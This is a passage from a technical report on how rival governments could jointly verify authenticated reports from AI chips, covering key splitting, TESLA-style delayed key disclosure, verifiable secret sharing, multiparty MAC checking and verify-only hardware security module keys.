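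The custodians also cannot rely on everyone to submit a true share. If government 3 goes last and submits 11 instead of 10, the calculation gives 14 and the genuine report appears to fail. Government 3 knows it added 1, so it subtracts 1 and is the only one to learn the true key.

Shamir's company had a device that accepted three executives' cards, rebuilt the signature key, signed the cheque and destroyed the key. Shamir noted that the device contains no secret between uses, so the company need not protect it against inspection. Rivals can also take such a device apart before a check. But during the check it holds the whole key, and they have to trust that it sends nothing out and erases everything. Cryptographers can also compute a tag while the key stays split, and *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) includes MACs among the functions for which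 the US standards agency wants such methods.

### A fresh key for each reporting period

A simpler remedy is to let checking expose the key, but only once the key is no longer useful. The chip uses a new key for each reporting period, say a day, and the custodians rebuild that day's key only after the deadline for its reports. Sandia's 1972 compromise also disclosed keys late, but the Americans knew each key in advance. Splitting the key prevents any government from knowing it before the deadline.

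A day would run like this:

1. Before the chip enters service, the dealer splits each day's key among the five custodians under a 3-of-5 rule.
2. On day 10, the chip sends its report with a tag made with key 10.
3. Each government that receives the report posts a copy, or a hash of it, to a common log before the deadline.
4. After the deadline, the custodians publish their shares of key 10. Anyone can rebuild the key and check the logged reports.
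5. Everyone rejects any report under key 10 that did not reach the log in time.

Each custodian would need only about 6 gigabytes of storage a year for a million chips with daily keys, at 16 bytes a share. The keys must be independent enough that earlier ones don't help anyone compute later ones.

If the assumptions hold, this arrangement appears to pass all four tests from the start of the report. A lone government can't forge a tag, and three honest custodians are enough to check one. All governments use the same tag and the same key, so the host can't deliberately cause a disagreement by damaging one copy. An outsider can repeat the whole check from the log if it trusts the log's times and believes that no three custodians pooled their shares early.

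Three colluding custodians can still forge reports for any day whose deadline hasn't passed, and a day's reports can go unchecked if three custodians are absent. Governments also learn of a violation only after the deadline, which means a delay of about a day for a daily location report. Timing a chip's reply to estimate its distance still works, because the server records when the reply arrived and can check the reply's tag later.

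### Letting the chip disclose its own keys

In this design, the custodians only keep each key secret until the deadline and then release it. The chip already has the key, so it can do this itself, as in a protocol called TESLA. Perrig, Song and colleagues designed TESLA for broadcasts to receivers who distrust one another (*Timed Efficient Stream Loss-Tolerant Authentication (TESLA)*, 2005).

TESLA produces its keys with a *hash chain*. For a year of daily reports, the chip picks a random number, K₃₆₅, and applies a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, to get K₃₆₄. It keeps applying the function to each new key until it reaches K₀, which it publishes. It then uses the keys in the opposite order, starting with K₁ on day 1. Anyone who learns K₁₀ can work out K₉ and all earlier keys but cannot work out K₁₁.

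The chip's report on day 10 contains the day number, a tag made with a value derived from K₁₀, and an older key that has expired. If the disclosure delay is two days, the report carries K₈, and K₁₀ comes out on day 12. A government that receives the report does the following:

1. It notes the arrival time and works out the latest day that the chip's clock could be showing.
2. If that is day 12 or later, the chip may already have disclosed K₁₀, so the government treats the report as unauthenticated. Otherwise it stores the report.
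3. When K₁₀ arrives, it applies the one-way function until it reaches a key it already trusts, such as K₈ or K₀.
4. It uses K₁₀ to check the tag on the stored report.

If the host drops the message containing K₁₀, the government can compute K₁₀ from any later key. The chip needs very little memory because it can store K₃₆₅ and recompute the other keys as needed.

This arrangement needs no custodians, so no bloc of governments can forge by pooling shares or block verification by withholding them. If the chip generates K₃₆₅ internally and releases only K₀, no dealer handles secret keys either, though somebody must still check that the chip did this. The arrangement still depends on assumptions about clocks, starting values and logs.

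If the host sets the chip's clock three days ahead, the chip discloses K₁₀ on day 9, and on day 10 the host can forge whatever report it wants. Perrig and colleagues require each receiver (here, the government) to know an upper bound on how far the sender's clock (here, the chip's) is ahead of its own. To get one, the government sends the chip a message at time *t*ᵣ by its own clock, and the chip replies with its time, *t*ₛ. The bound is *t*ₛ − *t*ᵣ, plus an allowance for drift. If the host delays the message on its way to the chip, *t*ₛ is later and the bound grows, so the government rejects more genuine reports but accepts no false ones. The exchange needs its own authentication, and the drift allowance must hold for a clock in the host's building. A tamper-resistant clock inside the chip would help.

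Receivers that only listen can't carry out this time-synchronization exchange, which is a known weakness in satellite navigation. *Time Synchronization of TESLA-enabled GNSS Receivers* (2024) proposes a modified network time protocol to deal with it. The best argument for having custodians disclose the keys is that they decide by their own clocks when the deadline has passed, so tampering with the chip's clock cannot release a key early.

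A government must be sure that K₀, the starting value, came from the chip. TESLA senders normally sign it, which brings back the signatures that symmetric keys were supposed to replace. A treaty could instead set up a register of every chip's K₀, recorded when the chip is made. A million 32-byte entries take 32 megabytes. The entries are not secret, but it must be impossible to swap one for another.

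By design, TESLA lets only receivers who got a message in time verify it. Once K₁₀ is public, anybody can make a valid tag for day 10, so a stored report proves nothing to a government that wasn't listening. Perrig and colleagues state that the protocol can't prove a message's origin to third parties. A shared log of when each report arrived appears to fill this gap, as long as nobody can backdate an entry. To guard against backdating, each government could keep its own copy and compare its latest hash with the others' each day, before the keys are released. A government that tried to insert an old report would then have to persuade the others to change their copies.

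Delayed disclosure already works on a large scale. Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, authenticates its navigation data with an adapted version of TESLA, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*. The service formally began on 24 July 2025, and *From Testing to Operations*, by the EU's space programme agency, EUSPA, reports that it is mandatory in the newest smart tachographs, the devices that record lorry drivers' hours. Galileo handles the problem of the starting value by requiring receivers to fetch certified public keys first. The service took over a decade to develop and is due to add authentication for the American GPS signals, according to the Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA*.

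Galileo is a reason for confidence in the protocol, but less so for its use on chips. Galileo's satellites are in orbit and belong to the party whose messages they authenticate, whereas an AI chip sits in a building that the host state controls. A host that extracts K₃₆₅ can forge every report for the rest of the year.

### Catching false shares

Custodians who do hold shares have to trust the dealer. Suppose the dealer in the toy example gives government 5 the share 12 instead of 11. Governments 1, 2 and 3 still recover 13, but governments 1, 2 and 5 get 16. Both groups followed the procedure, yet one accepts the chip's next report and the other rejects it. Government 5 can't detect the error from its share alone, because any number from 0 to 16 could be a valid share.

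*Verifiable secret sharing* lets each custodian check its share on the day it arrives. In Feldman's *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing* (1987), the dealer publishes the parabola's three coefficients disguised by exponentiation, which turns sums into products: 8^a × 8^b = 8^(a+b).

In the toy example, the dealer computes powers of 8 with arithmetic that wraps at 103. These powers repeat every 17 steps, which matches the arithmetic of the shares. The dealer converts the coefficients 13, 10 and 2 into 8¹³ = 30, 8¹⁰ = 93 and 8² = 64, and announces the results to everyone. Government 3 has the share 10, and f(3) = 13 + 10·3 + 2·9, so it checks whether 8¹⁰ equals 30 × 93³ × 64⁹. Both sides come to 93. Government 5 does the same with its false share and gets 81 on one side and 23 on the other, so it rejects the share. Everyone can run the same check on shares submitted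 later, which exposes a custodian who submits a false one.

Finding 13 from 30 is easy here because there are only 17 powers to try. With numbers hundreds of digits long, this is the *discrete logarithm* problem, which ordinary computers can't solve in practice but a large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could. A government with such a computer could compute the whole key by itself from the published value for the constant term. Feldman's scheme would still detect false shares, but the threshold would no longer protect the key. Short-lived keys don't entirely avoid the danger, because if the dealer splits ten years of daily keys at the factory, the disguised coefficients for the last year are public for nine years before the chip uses those keys.

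*Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Pedersen, 1992) has the dealer disguise each coefficient with a second random number and a second base. Nobody may know how the second base is related to the first, because a dealer who worked it out could hand out inconsistent shares undetected. If the second base in the toy example is 14, the dealer can disguise the key 13 with the random number 3 as 8¹³ × 14³ = 23. But 23 is also 8¹² × 14¹⁰, and every other key fits with some random number, so 23 reveals nothing about the key, even to someone with unlimited computing power.

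If discrete logarithms become easy to compute, the check on the dealer fails. Someone who works out that 14 = 8⁵ can open the commitment 23 as either key 13 or key 12. A dealer who knows that exponent could hand out inconsistent shares that all pass the check.

Pedersen also showed that no scheme in which only the dealer sends messages can have both strengths. Suppose that even a dealer with unlimited computing power couldn't pass off a false share. Then any share that passes government 3's check must lead to the same key. With enough computing power, governments 1 and 2 could try possible shares for government 3 until one passed, then combine it with their own to get the key.

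### Replacements that survive a quantum computer

Hash functions can replace discrete logarithms. *Π* (Baghery, 2023) describes a scheme in which the dealer draws a second random parabola, r(x), as a mask. For each custodian *i*, the dealer publishes a hash of the pair f(i) and r(i). The dealer then hashes all these hashes together to get a number, *d*, and publishes the combined parabola z(x) = r(x) + d·f(x).

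Suppose r(x) = 5 + 3x + 4x² and *d* is 6. Then z(x) wraps to 15 + 12x + 16x², and z(3) = 8. Government 3's share is 10, so it computes 8 − 6 × 10 = −52, which wraps to 16. This equals r(3), so hashing 10 and 16 together gives the hash that the dealer published. To make a false share pass, the dealer would have to choose a matching false mask before learning *d*, because *d* depends on the hashes. A guess succeeds once in 17 attempts in the toy version, and practically never with full-size numbers.

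Each custodian does little work per share, evaluating one parabola and computing two hashes. The scheme needs more than half of the custodians to be honest, which still holds under the 3-of-5 rule when two cheat. Its secrecy depends on the hash function, whereas secrecy in Pedersen's scheme is unconditional.

Two rivals alone can't have an honest majority if either might cheat. *Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority* describes a version that doesn't need one, but it still relies on discrete logarithms. Most research assumes an honest majority mainly so that a cheating recipient can't stop an honest dealer from completing the split, and two custodians don't have that protection.

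If outsiders should also be able to check the dealer's work, the scheme could be based on lattice problems instead. *Publicly Verifiable Secret Sharing* (2025) describes such a scheme, and researchers believe lattice problems resist quantum attack.

Governments that already use Pedersen's scheme could keep using it for longer. Jakobsson and Finlow-Bates (2026), in *Proof in a Bottle*, a preprint from the company Artema Labs, propose that the dealer also post a salted hash (one that mixes in a random secret number) of each share on a public ledger before quantum computers can break discrete logarithms. A custodian with a quantum computer could later compute a false share that passes Pedersen's check, but it wouldn't match the hash. This works only if the dealer had no quantum computer when it split the key and the ledger moves to quantum-safe methods in time. A treaty starting now would do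 better to use hashes throughout.

Older schemes avoid unproven mathematical assumptions by having the custodians exchange messages to test their shares. Pedersen cites two that tolerate cheating by fewer than a third of the participants, and one that tolerates cheating by fewer than half. He preferred schemes that need no such exchanges because a dealer could use them by post. Five governments with permanent missions in the same city could manage the exchanges, although they would need to check many keys in one batch.

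In the design with daily keys, a simpler safeguard may be enough. The dealer publishes a hash of each day's key in advance. After the deadline, governments that rebuild a key hash it and compare, so no group can be misled into using a wrong one. If two of the five shares are false, the governments can try all ten possible trios, and at least one will give the right key. Verifiable sharing would have exposed the dealer on the first day, whereas the hash reveals a bad split only when the custodians need the key. If too many shares are false, they lose that day's reports.

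Neither method shows that the key the custodians share is the key inside the chip. A dealer could correctly split some other key, and every genuine report would then fail. To test for this, the custodians can pick several future days at random, have the chip tag a test message with each of those days' keys, then rebuild the keys and check the tags. The chip must never use those keys for real reports. A dealer who had substituted half of the keys would escape a test of 20 days about once in a million attempts, but one who had substituted a single day's key would probably go unnoticed.

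## Can governments check a tag together without ever assembling the key?

Publishing each key after a deadline suits keys that last a day, but if a chip has one permanent key in its circuitry, or a treaty requires a verdict within seconds, the custodians have to check the tag while the key stays split. They can do this with *multiparty computation* (MPC), a protocol in which several parties compute a result from their secret inputs without showing those inputs to one another.

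In the joint check, each custodian contributes its share of the key without revealing it. The report and its tag are public. Each custodian learns only whether the tag is accepted or rejected.

### Why nobody may see the recomputed tag

It would be simpler for the custodians to compute the correct tag together and print it for comparison with the one that arrived, but anyone who could request a check could then forge reports. Government A could write a report that falsely places a chip at an undeclared site, attach a random tag and submit it. The check would fail but print the correct tag for the false report, and A could then resubmit the report with that tag.

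Ebrahimi's *Security Strengthening of Threshold Symmetric Schemes* describes the same leak in a scheme for encrypted messages. A dishonest custodian alters an encrypted message and asks the others to help decrypt it. While they check its tag together, the dishonest custodian may learn the correct tag for the altered message and can then submit that message as genuine. Ebrahimi avoids the problem by using signatures instead of MACs, so each custodian can check a message alone.

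The usual definition of a threshold MAC doesn't rule out this leak, because it covers making tags together but not checking them in private. Under a 3-of-5 rule, one dishonest custodian needs answers from two honest ones to complete a tag. Under Ebrahimi's definition, a scheme is therefore insecure only if the dishonest custodian ends up with more than one valid tag for every two answers it collects. So a scheme can count as secure even if honest custodians, by answering questions about invented reports, help the dishonest one forge tags for them.

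The American standards agency, NIST, follows the same convention in its call for threshold schemes. In the call, Brandão and Peralta list MAC "tag generation" but no version that accepts or rejects a tag. They let teams leave the finished tag split into shares, so governments could add a last step that privately compares it with the tag being checked.

No protocol stops *t* custodians from forging a tag together. They can run the joint computation on any report and leave out the step that hides the tag, or pool their shares and rebuild the key. The joint check does stop fewer than *t* custodians from forging, however many checks they have taken part in, whereas rebuilding the key for a check gives the key to everyone present.

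### A tag that governments can compute in pieces

The toy MAC that multiplies the report by one secret number and adds another suits joint checking well. If the secret numbers are *a* and *b* and the report is *h*, then tag = *a*·*h* + *b*, with arithmetic that wraps at 101 as before. With *a* = 37, *b* = 52 and *h* = 9, the tag is 333 + 52 = 385, which wraps to 82.

Three governments hold shares of *a* and *b* that add up to the real values. Each multiplies its share of *a* by 9 and adds its share of *b*.

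| Government | Share of *a* | Share of *b* | Partial tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 9 |
| B | 15 | 30 | 64 |
| C | 12 | 2 | 9 |
| Sum | 37 | 52 | 82 |

The partial tags add up to the correct tag because everyone knows *h*, and multiplying each share of *a* by *h* and adding the results gives *a* times *h*. The governments don't have to communicate until they combine their partial tags. The same calculation works on Shamir's shares. If each government holds a point on one random parabola for *a* and a point on another for *b*, the partial tags lie on a new parabola whose value at zero is the tag, so any three of five governments can compute it.

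The drawback is the amount of key material. The chip can keep *a* for its whole life but needs a fresh *b* for each report, which takes 16 bytes with 128-bit numbers. A chip that reports hourly for five years sends about 43,800 reports, so it needs about 0.7 megabytes of secret numbers. Each custodian needs the same amount for each chip, or 0.7 terabytes for a million chips, which fits on one ordinary disk. In practice *h* would be a 256-bit hash of the report, to keep the host from finding two reports with the same *h*. The chip would then need two fixed multipliers, one for each half of the hash.

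Keeping *a* for years makes a printed tag even more dangerous. Suppose the chip's genuine report for some hour is 9, with the tag 82. Government A submits an invented report, 10, for the same hour, and the custodians print the correct tag, 18. Government A subtracts 82 from 18 and gets −64, which wraps to 37, the value of *a*. It can then add 1 to any later report it sees from this chip and 37 to the tag, and the altered report will pass.

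### Revealing a match and nothing else

The governments only need to know whether the recomputed tag minus the received tag is zero. They can multiply this difference by a secret random nonzero number *r* and publish the product. If the tags match, the product is zero. Otherwise, it is a random nonzero number that reveals only that the tags differ.

The multiplication would normally need a joint protocol, because both factors are secret. But whoever splits the key can avoid this by giving out shares of *r*, *r*·*a* and *r*·*b* in advance for each report. Each custodian then multiplies its share of *r*·*a* by *h*, adds its share of *r*·*b* and subtracts its share of *r* times the received tag. The custodians' results add up to *r* times the difference.

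Suppose *r* is 5, so that *r*·*a* wraps to 84 and *r*·*b* to 58. The last two columns show what each government announces for the genuine report and for an invented report of 10 with a made-up tag of 50.

| Government | Share of *r* | Share of *r*·*a* | Share of *r*·*b* | Report 9, tag 82 | Report 10, tag 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 9 | 7 | 24 |
| B | 30 | 20 | 21 | 64 | 34 |
| C | 36 | 14 | 28 | 30 | 85 |
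| Sum | 5 | 84 | 58 | 0 | 42 |

The check gives zero for the genuine report, which everyone accepts, and 42 for the invented one, which everyone rejects. Nobody can work out the correct tag from 42, because each of the 100 possible non-zero differences gives 42 for some value of *r*. Storing three numbers per report instead of one raises total storage to about 2.1 megabytes per chip over five years.

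Each *r* is safe for only one check. If A could submit report 10 again under the same *r* with the tag 51, the sum would be 37. A could then subtract 37 from 42 to get *r* = 5, divide 42 by 5 to get 69 in this arithmetic, and add 69 to 50 to get the correct tag, 18. The custodians therefore need spare values of *r* for each hour. Otherwise, a rival could use up the only one by submitting junk before the real report arrives.

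### False numbers and early exits

A custodian who announces its number last can cheat to make a forgery pass. In the check of the invented report, A and B announce 24 and 34, and C should announce 85. If C announces 43 instead, the sum is 101, which wraps to zero, and the forged report passes.

To prevent this, each custodian first publishes a hash of its number combined with a random string, and reveals the number only after all the hashes are published. C then has to choose its false number without seeing the others' numbers, so its chance of success is about 1 in 100 in the toy version and negligible with 128-bit numbers.

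C can still make a genuine report fail by committing to any wrong number. If the governments use a 3-of-5 rule and all five take part, they can detect this because the five numbers should lie on one parabola. If one number is false, the other four still lie on a parabola and the false one falls off it. If two are false, the governments can tell that something is wrong but not always who is responsible.

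C can also wait for the others to reveal their numbers, then work out the verdict and go offline without revealing its own. If the check needs all three governments, A and B learn nothing. Cryptographers call such a protocol *secure with abort*, meaning that a cheat can't change the verdict but can withhold it from the others. When five custodians run a 3-of-5 check, the remaining four can finish without the one that left, but if two rivals are the only custodians, the one left behind can't finish.

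### Ten ordinary keys instead of one split key

The arithmetic MAC needs a large stock of secret numbers. Another method, more than 20 years old, works with any standard MAC. As in the XOR version of a 3-of-5 split, there are ten strings, each held by three governments, but here each string is a complete MAC key. The chip holds all ten keys, computes a tag with each and XORs the ten tags into a single 16-byte tag.

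Each government holds six keys. To check a tag, A computes the tags for its six keys, B for the three of its keys that A lacks, and C for the one key that both A and B lack. Each XORs its tags together, and the three results are shares of the correct tag. The governments then compare the correct tag with the received one, using a random multiplier to hide the difference as before, but the multiplication now requires a short joint protocol. Any two governments are missing one key between them, so they can't predict the combined tag.

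The number of keys rises quickly with the number of governments. Under a 5-of-9 rule, the chip holds 126 keys and each government holds 70. A 7-of-13 rule needs 1,716 keys in the chip, and an 11-of-21 rule needs more than 350,000. This is no obstacle for a treaty with up to nine custodians, since an AI chip can compute 126 MACs an hour with negligible load. However, the chip's firmware must be written for this scheme, and changing the threshold requires new keys in every chip.

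A *threshold pseudorandom function* generalises this idea. It is a keyed function whose output looks random and which *t* custodians, but no fewer, can compute together. Ebrahimi shows that any such function provides a threshold MAC, and proves that an existing construction from ordinary keyed functions meets his stricter definition of security.

Some threshold functions need only one key per chip, because they raise a hash of the report to a secret power. Suppose the hash is 8, the key is 13 and the arithmetic wraps at 103. Three governments with the shares 6, 3 and 4 compute 8⁶, 8³ and 8⁴. Multiplying the results gives 8¹³, which wraps to 30, the tag. However, a government with a large quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to work out the key from a single report and its tag, and avoiding that danger was the main reason to consider symmetric keys.

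### Standard MACs, gate by gate

Chips already in use can compute standard MACs and may not be able to compute anything else. To check a MAC jointly, the governments treat its computation as a circuit of XOR and AND gates and evaluate it with every value split into shares. Each party can compute XOR gates on its own shares without communicating, but AND gates require the parties to exchange messages.

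Morita, Pohle and colleagues (2026), in *Symphony*, plan a set of such protocols for three parties. They split each secret bit *x* into three parts whose XOR is *x*. Party 1 holds parts 1 and 2, party 2 holds parts 2 and 3, and party 3 holds parts 3 and 1. To compute *x* AND *y*, the parties need the nine products of a part of *x* and a part of *y*. Each party can compute three of them:

- party 1 computes *x*₁*y*₁, *x*₁*y*₂ and *x*₂*y*₁;
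- party 2 computes *x*₂*y*₂, *x*₂*y*₃ and *x*₃*y*₂;
- party 3 computes *x*₃*y*₃, *x*₃*y*₁ and *x*₁*y*₃.

For each AND gate, each party XORs its three products, masks the result with a random bit and sends this single masked bit to a neighbour, so that each part is again held by two parties. Extra checks at the end detect whether anyone sent a wrong bit.

The number of AND gates roughly measures how much work it takes to check a standard MAC. The figures below assume that the parties do the steps that depend only on the key just once for each chip, and that the chip authenticates a 32-byte hash of its report. The gate counts come from standard circuits for each function.

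| MAC | Joint work per report | AND gates | Layers of AND gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMAC with AES-128 | 1 AES block | 5,120 | 60 |
| CMAC with AES-128 | 2 AES blocks | 10,240 | 120 |
| KMAC128 | 1 run of the SHA-3 permutation | 38,400 | 24 |
| HMAC with SHA-256 | 2 runs of the SHA-256 compression step | about 45,000 | about 3,200 |

AES is the standard cipher for encrypting data in 16-byte blocks, and SHA-256 and SHA-3 are standard hash functions. The last column matters when the parties are far apart, because they can't compute a layer until they have exchanged messages about the one before it. HMAC is the most common of these MACs and the worst suited to joint checking between continents. Governments that want protection against Grover's algorithm would probably choose AES-256, which takes about 40% more computation because it has 14 internal rounds instead of the 10 in AES-128.

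### GMAC lets the governments work ahead

GMAC takes little computation because it is the toy MAC with its secret numbers generated by a cipher. The fixed multiplier *a* is the encryption of a block of zeros, and the fresh number *b* is the encryption of a counter that goes up by one with each report. Longer reports use several powers of *a*, one for each 16-byte block.

The counter doesn't depend on the content of the report, so the custodians could apparently compute shares of future values of *b* in advance. When a report arrives, they would need only the arithmetic from the toy example and the masked comparison. They would no longer have to store 0.7 megabytes per chip, because each value of *b* comes from the split key. This is secure only if the chip never reuses a counter value. Two reports with the same counter would reveal *a*, just as the printed tag did, so a host that could reset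 the chip's counter by cutting its power might learn enough to forge a tag.

TLSNotary's *Computing MAC in 2PC* describes a working use of split GMAC keys. TLSNotary is a protocol that lets a user prove to others what a website sent. The user and a second party, the notary, jointly act as one end of the encrypted connection. Each holds an XOR share of *a* and of *b*, so neither can authenticate a message to the website without the other.

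The two parties can't compute the powers of *a* separately, because the square of a sum is not the sum of the squares. They first convert their shares from a sum into a product, so that each can raise its own factor to any power, and then convert the powers back into sums. Both conversions use *oblivious transfer*, a protocol in which a sender offers two messages and the receiver gets one of them, without the sender learning which. Governments would have to do this only once per chip, because the powers of *a* don't change between reports.

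A dishonest user can manipulate its side of the conversion so that part of the notary's share leaks. TLSNotary deals with this by checking the user's work after the connection closes, when the MAC key is no longer useful. But a notary that controls the network could trick the user into thinking the connection had closed, obtain the user's share, and forge a message to the website while the connection was still open. TLSNotary therefore makes sure the website has ended the connection before the user reveals anything.

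Governments could check one another's work by opening the records if the chip used a new key every day. With a permanent key they could never safely do so, so they would need a protocol that catches cheating during the computation.

### How many custodians may be dishonest

Symphony assumes that at most one of its three parties cheats. Any two parties together hold all three parts of the key, so two colluders can forge tags. This 2-of-3 rule could suit two rivals and a neutral state. But if one party stops responding, the others wait for a fixed time and then abort, so a single government can block the check even though the other two hold the whole key.

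Cui, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMPC*, plan a protocol that works for two or more parties and stays secure if all but one of them cheat. It could serve as a fallback for Symphony, because the two remaining governments could finish the check without either learning the key. It could also support a 3-of-5 rule, under which any three custodians could run the check and two dishonest ones among them couldn't extract the third's share. If one walked out, the other two could start again with a fourth. Such a protocol needs more computation and traffic than one that assumes an honest majority.

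MiniMPC uses *garbled circuits*, which need only a few rounds of messages. In the basic two-party version, one party chooses two random labels for every wire, one for 0 and one for 1. For each AND gate, it encrypts the correct output label under each combination of input labels. The other party receives one label per input wire, using oblivious transfer for its own secret inputs. It can then decrypt exactly one output label per gate, but never learns which bits the labels stand for. Cui and colleagues spread the garbling over all the parties and authenticate the bits, so that no party can garble the wrong circuit undetected.

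A third project, Threshcon, tolerates dishonesty by fewer than a third of the parties, according to NIST's *TCPT2* (2026), a collection of preview-talk abstracts. That means one cheat among five custodians, two among seven or four among thirteen. In return, its secrecy doesn't depend on limits to the attacker's computing power. Threshcon computes Ascon, a cipher that NIST has standardised for small devices. Ascon also produces a tag, so it could authenticate chip reports if chips supported it.

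The security proofs for both Symphony and MiniMPC assume that the attacker decides at the start which parties to corrupt. But an intelligence service might first watch several checks, see which government has the weakest security and then break into it. Cui and colleagues intend to study this case, but they aren't sure they can prove their protocol secure against it without making it slower.

Participation also affects who believes the result. Suppose A, B and C run a check and announce that a report is valid. D and E hold shares but took no part, so they have only the word of three governments that could have forged the report together. D can ask to take part in another check, but a state without a share can't. Nor can it rerun the computation itself, as it could if the custodians published the key after it expired. It has to trust that at least one of the three is honest.

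### Which parts a quantum computer could break

A joint check uses more cryptography than the MAC itself, and some of it may be vulnerable to quantum computers. Morita and colleagues expect their protocols to resist quantum attack, except for the secure channels that carry the messages. Those channels use TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, which usually sets up its keys with mathematics that a quantum computer could break using Shor's algorithm. A host state could record the custodians' traffic now and decrypt it in the 2030s. The shares in that traffic might be enough to rebuild the chip's key, which would matter if the key were still in use.

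TLS can also start from a secret that both ends already share, and Symphony supports this option. A handful of governments could exchange such secrets by courier, which would remove the weakness without any new cryptography. This would be harder for large companies with thousands of changing connections.

MiniMPC needs a small number of oblivious transfers to get started, and then uses only ciphers and hash functions. Cui and colleagues leave the starting method open, so the treaty parties could pick a quantum-resistant one based on lattice problems.

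Custodians may want to publish commitments to their shares so that nobody can submit a false one, but this can introduce a third weak point. Brandão and Peralta warn that committing to an AES-256 key with elliptic curves would make the whole scheme vulnerable to quantum attack, even though AES-256 alone is not. The hash-based commitments that work for splitting a key avoid this.

### Speed against a million chips

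If a million chips report once an hour, the custodians have to check about 278 reports a second. Symphony's measurements come from three servers with 16-core processors, linked by a local network that carried 9.47 gigabits a second. The servers encrypted 100,000 AES blocks in one batch, in three different modes.

| Mode | Rounds of messages | Traffic per block | Blocks per second, all work included |
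|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total speed | 30 | 3,200 bits | 42,799 |
| More work in advance | 2 in advance, 20 after | 4,320 bits | 40,533 |
| Shortest delay | 2 in advance, 10 after | 6,080 bits | 22,280 |

The modes need fewer rounds than the AES circuit has layers because Symphony looks up AES's only non-linear step in a table. The parties prepare a random secret position *r* and shares of a list that has a 1 at position *r* and 0 everywhere else. They then reveal the secret input XORed with *r*, which leaks nothing about the input. They use this value to rearrange the public table so that the 1 lines up with the correct entry, and each party can finish the lookup using only its own shares.

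A GMAC check needs one AES block, so the fastest mode would handle about 150 times the required load. This estimate leaves out the comparison step, which adds little, and the one-off work for each chip. The traffic for a million chips would be about 400 megabytes an hour, or two or three times that if the figure covers only one party. An ordinary office connection could carry it.

These servers were in the same place, but governments' servers would be on different continents. If a message takes 100 milliseconds to cross, 30 rounds take 3 seconds and 10 rounds take 1 second. The custodians can check a whole hour's reports in one batch, which needs no more rounds than a single report. By this estimate, a million GMAC checks would take a little over 20 seconds of computation and 3 seconds of waiting for messages, plus the time needed to send the data. Nobody appears to have timed MAC checks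 between servers on different continents.

HMAC would be slower. Its 45,000 AND gates would require each party to send about 5.6 gigabytes an hour for a million chips, which is still modest. But its 3,200 layers, at 100 milliseconds each, would take more than five minutes per batch. That is fast enough for hourly reports but not for a system that has to react in seconds. Morita and colleagues haven't published speeds for any of their MACs. In January 2026, they were still writing the code for those and for hash functions.

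Garbled circuits avoid the long wait but send much more data. For three parties with an honest majority, Morita and colleagues put the traffic at 120 times that of ordinary gate-by-gate evaluation, which works out to about 77 kilobytes per AES block. A million GMAC checks an hour would then need an average of about 170 megabits a second, and the same number of HMAC checks about 1.5 gigabits a second.

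Protocols that tolerate a dishonest majority are slower still. Cui and colleagues have no measurements of their current one, but they expect it to outperform the earlier protocols it builds on. Three of them, Wang, Ranellucci and Katz, published one of these earlier protocols in 2017. With three parties on a local network, it computed one AES block in 95 milliseconds. At that speed, 278 checks a second would occupy about 27 sets of machines. With 128 parties on five continents, one block took just under three minutes. No treaty would need nearly that many custodians, so this result is a poor guide to the speed for five, but it shows that strangers' machines around the world can complete such a computation.

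Threshcon's team is still working on its implementation, which builds on research by Schwarz, Pohle and colleagues (2025). That research reduced the traffic parties need to compute Ascon jointly, and one of its test cases had 13 parties.

These figures suggest that speed is not the main obstacle with three custodians and an hourly GMAC report. There is much less evidence for five or more custodians, a dishonest majority, or HMAC.

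### How mature the technology is

Symphony, MiniMPC and Threshcon are all plans for submissions to NIST's call. NIST is collecting reference material on threshold cryptography, including specifications and open-source code, for public analysis. The call is not a competition to choose a standard, although NIST may follow it with one. Teams first had to submit a short preview and give a talk. NIST lists 60 previews from three rounds, and only these three cover standard ciphers, hash functions or MACs. Most of the others concern signatures or computing on encrypted data.

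The original deadline for full submissions was 19 October 2026. NIST later postponed the decision until after the third round of talks, which ended on 13 October, and by 20 November it had not posted a new date. It expects to publish a first report on the submissions in about 2027, but that may be delayed too.

Public analysis has already proved useful. TALUS, a previewed scheme for joint signing, had a flaw that let an attacker recover the key, and revised slides from September describe a fix. A treaty that adopted one of the MAC protocols today would rely on code that few outsiders have examined.

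Symphony can leave a finished tag in shares, as a private comparison requires, but the plan doesn't include the comparison, so the custodians would also have to add that step themselves. Morita and colleagues advise against using their basic building blocks for other computations, because some of them skip safety checks that the complete protocols add later. Somebody would have to specify the accept-or-reject step, prove it secure and persuade every government to run it.

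Governments that distrust one another's hardware could at least start from mathematics that their own experts helped to write. MiniMPC's 14 authors include researchers at China's State Key Laboratory of Cryptology, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, several American universities and Google. NIST's *MPTS 2026* (2026), the workshop that hosted the first previews, drew more than 600 registrations from over 50 countries.

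## Could a jointly controlled security module do the checking?

The software needed to check a standard MAC by joint computation is still in development. For tasks such as checking card PINs, banks have long used *hardware security modules* (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that store and use keys without revealing them, even to the banks' own staff. Rival governments could put the chips' keys in one HSM, which would receive a report and its tag and return only "valid" or "invalid". No government would see the keys, and the module could check a standard MAC at full speed. However, the module would hold the keys whole, so every government would have to trust it.

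### A key that can check tags but not make them

Software usually talks to an HSM through PKCS #11, an interface standard from the industry body OASIS. Each key in the module has attributes that control what the module will do with it. For MAC keys, making tags and checking tags are separate permissions. To get a verify-only key, the governments would choose these settings:

| Attribute | Setting | Effect |
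|---|---|---|
| CKA_VERIFY | on | The module checks tags |
| CKA_SIGN | off | It refuses to make tags |
| CKA_ENCRYPT, CKA_DECRYPT, CKA_DERIVE | off | It refuses to use the key for anything else |
| CKA_SENSITIVE | on | It never shows the key unencrypted |
| CKA_EXTRACTABLE | off | It never exports the key, even encrypted |
| CKA_MODIFIABLE, CKA_COPYABLE | off | Nobody can change these settings, or copy the key and give the copy new ones |

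A government that asks the module to make a tag with this key gets the error CKR_KEY_FUNCTION_NOT_PERMITTED. If it submits a wrong tag for checking, it gets CKR_SIGNATURE_INVALID, which doesn't indicate what the correct tag is. The module does the private comparison that governments would otherwise have to build with MPC. Commercial modules already offer this. Thales' *Functions for verifying signatures and MACs* describes a verify command that works as PKCS #11 specifies.

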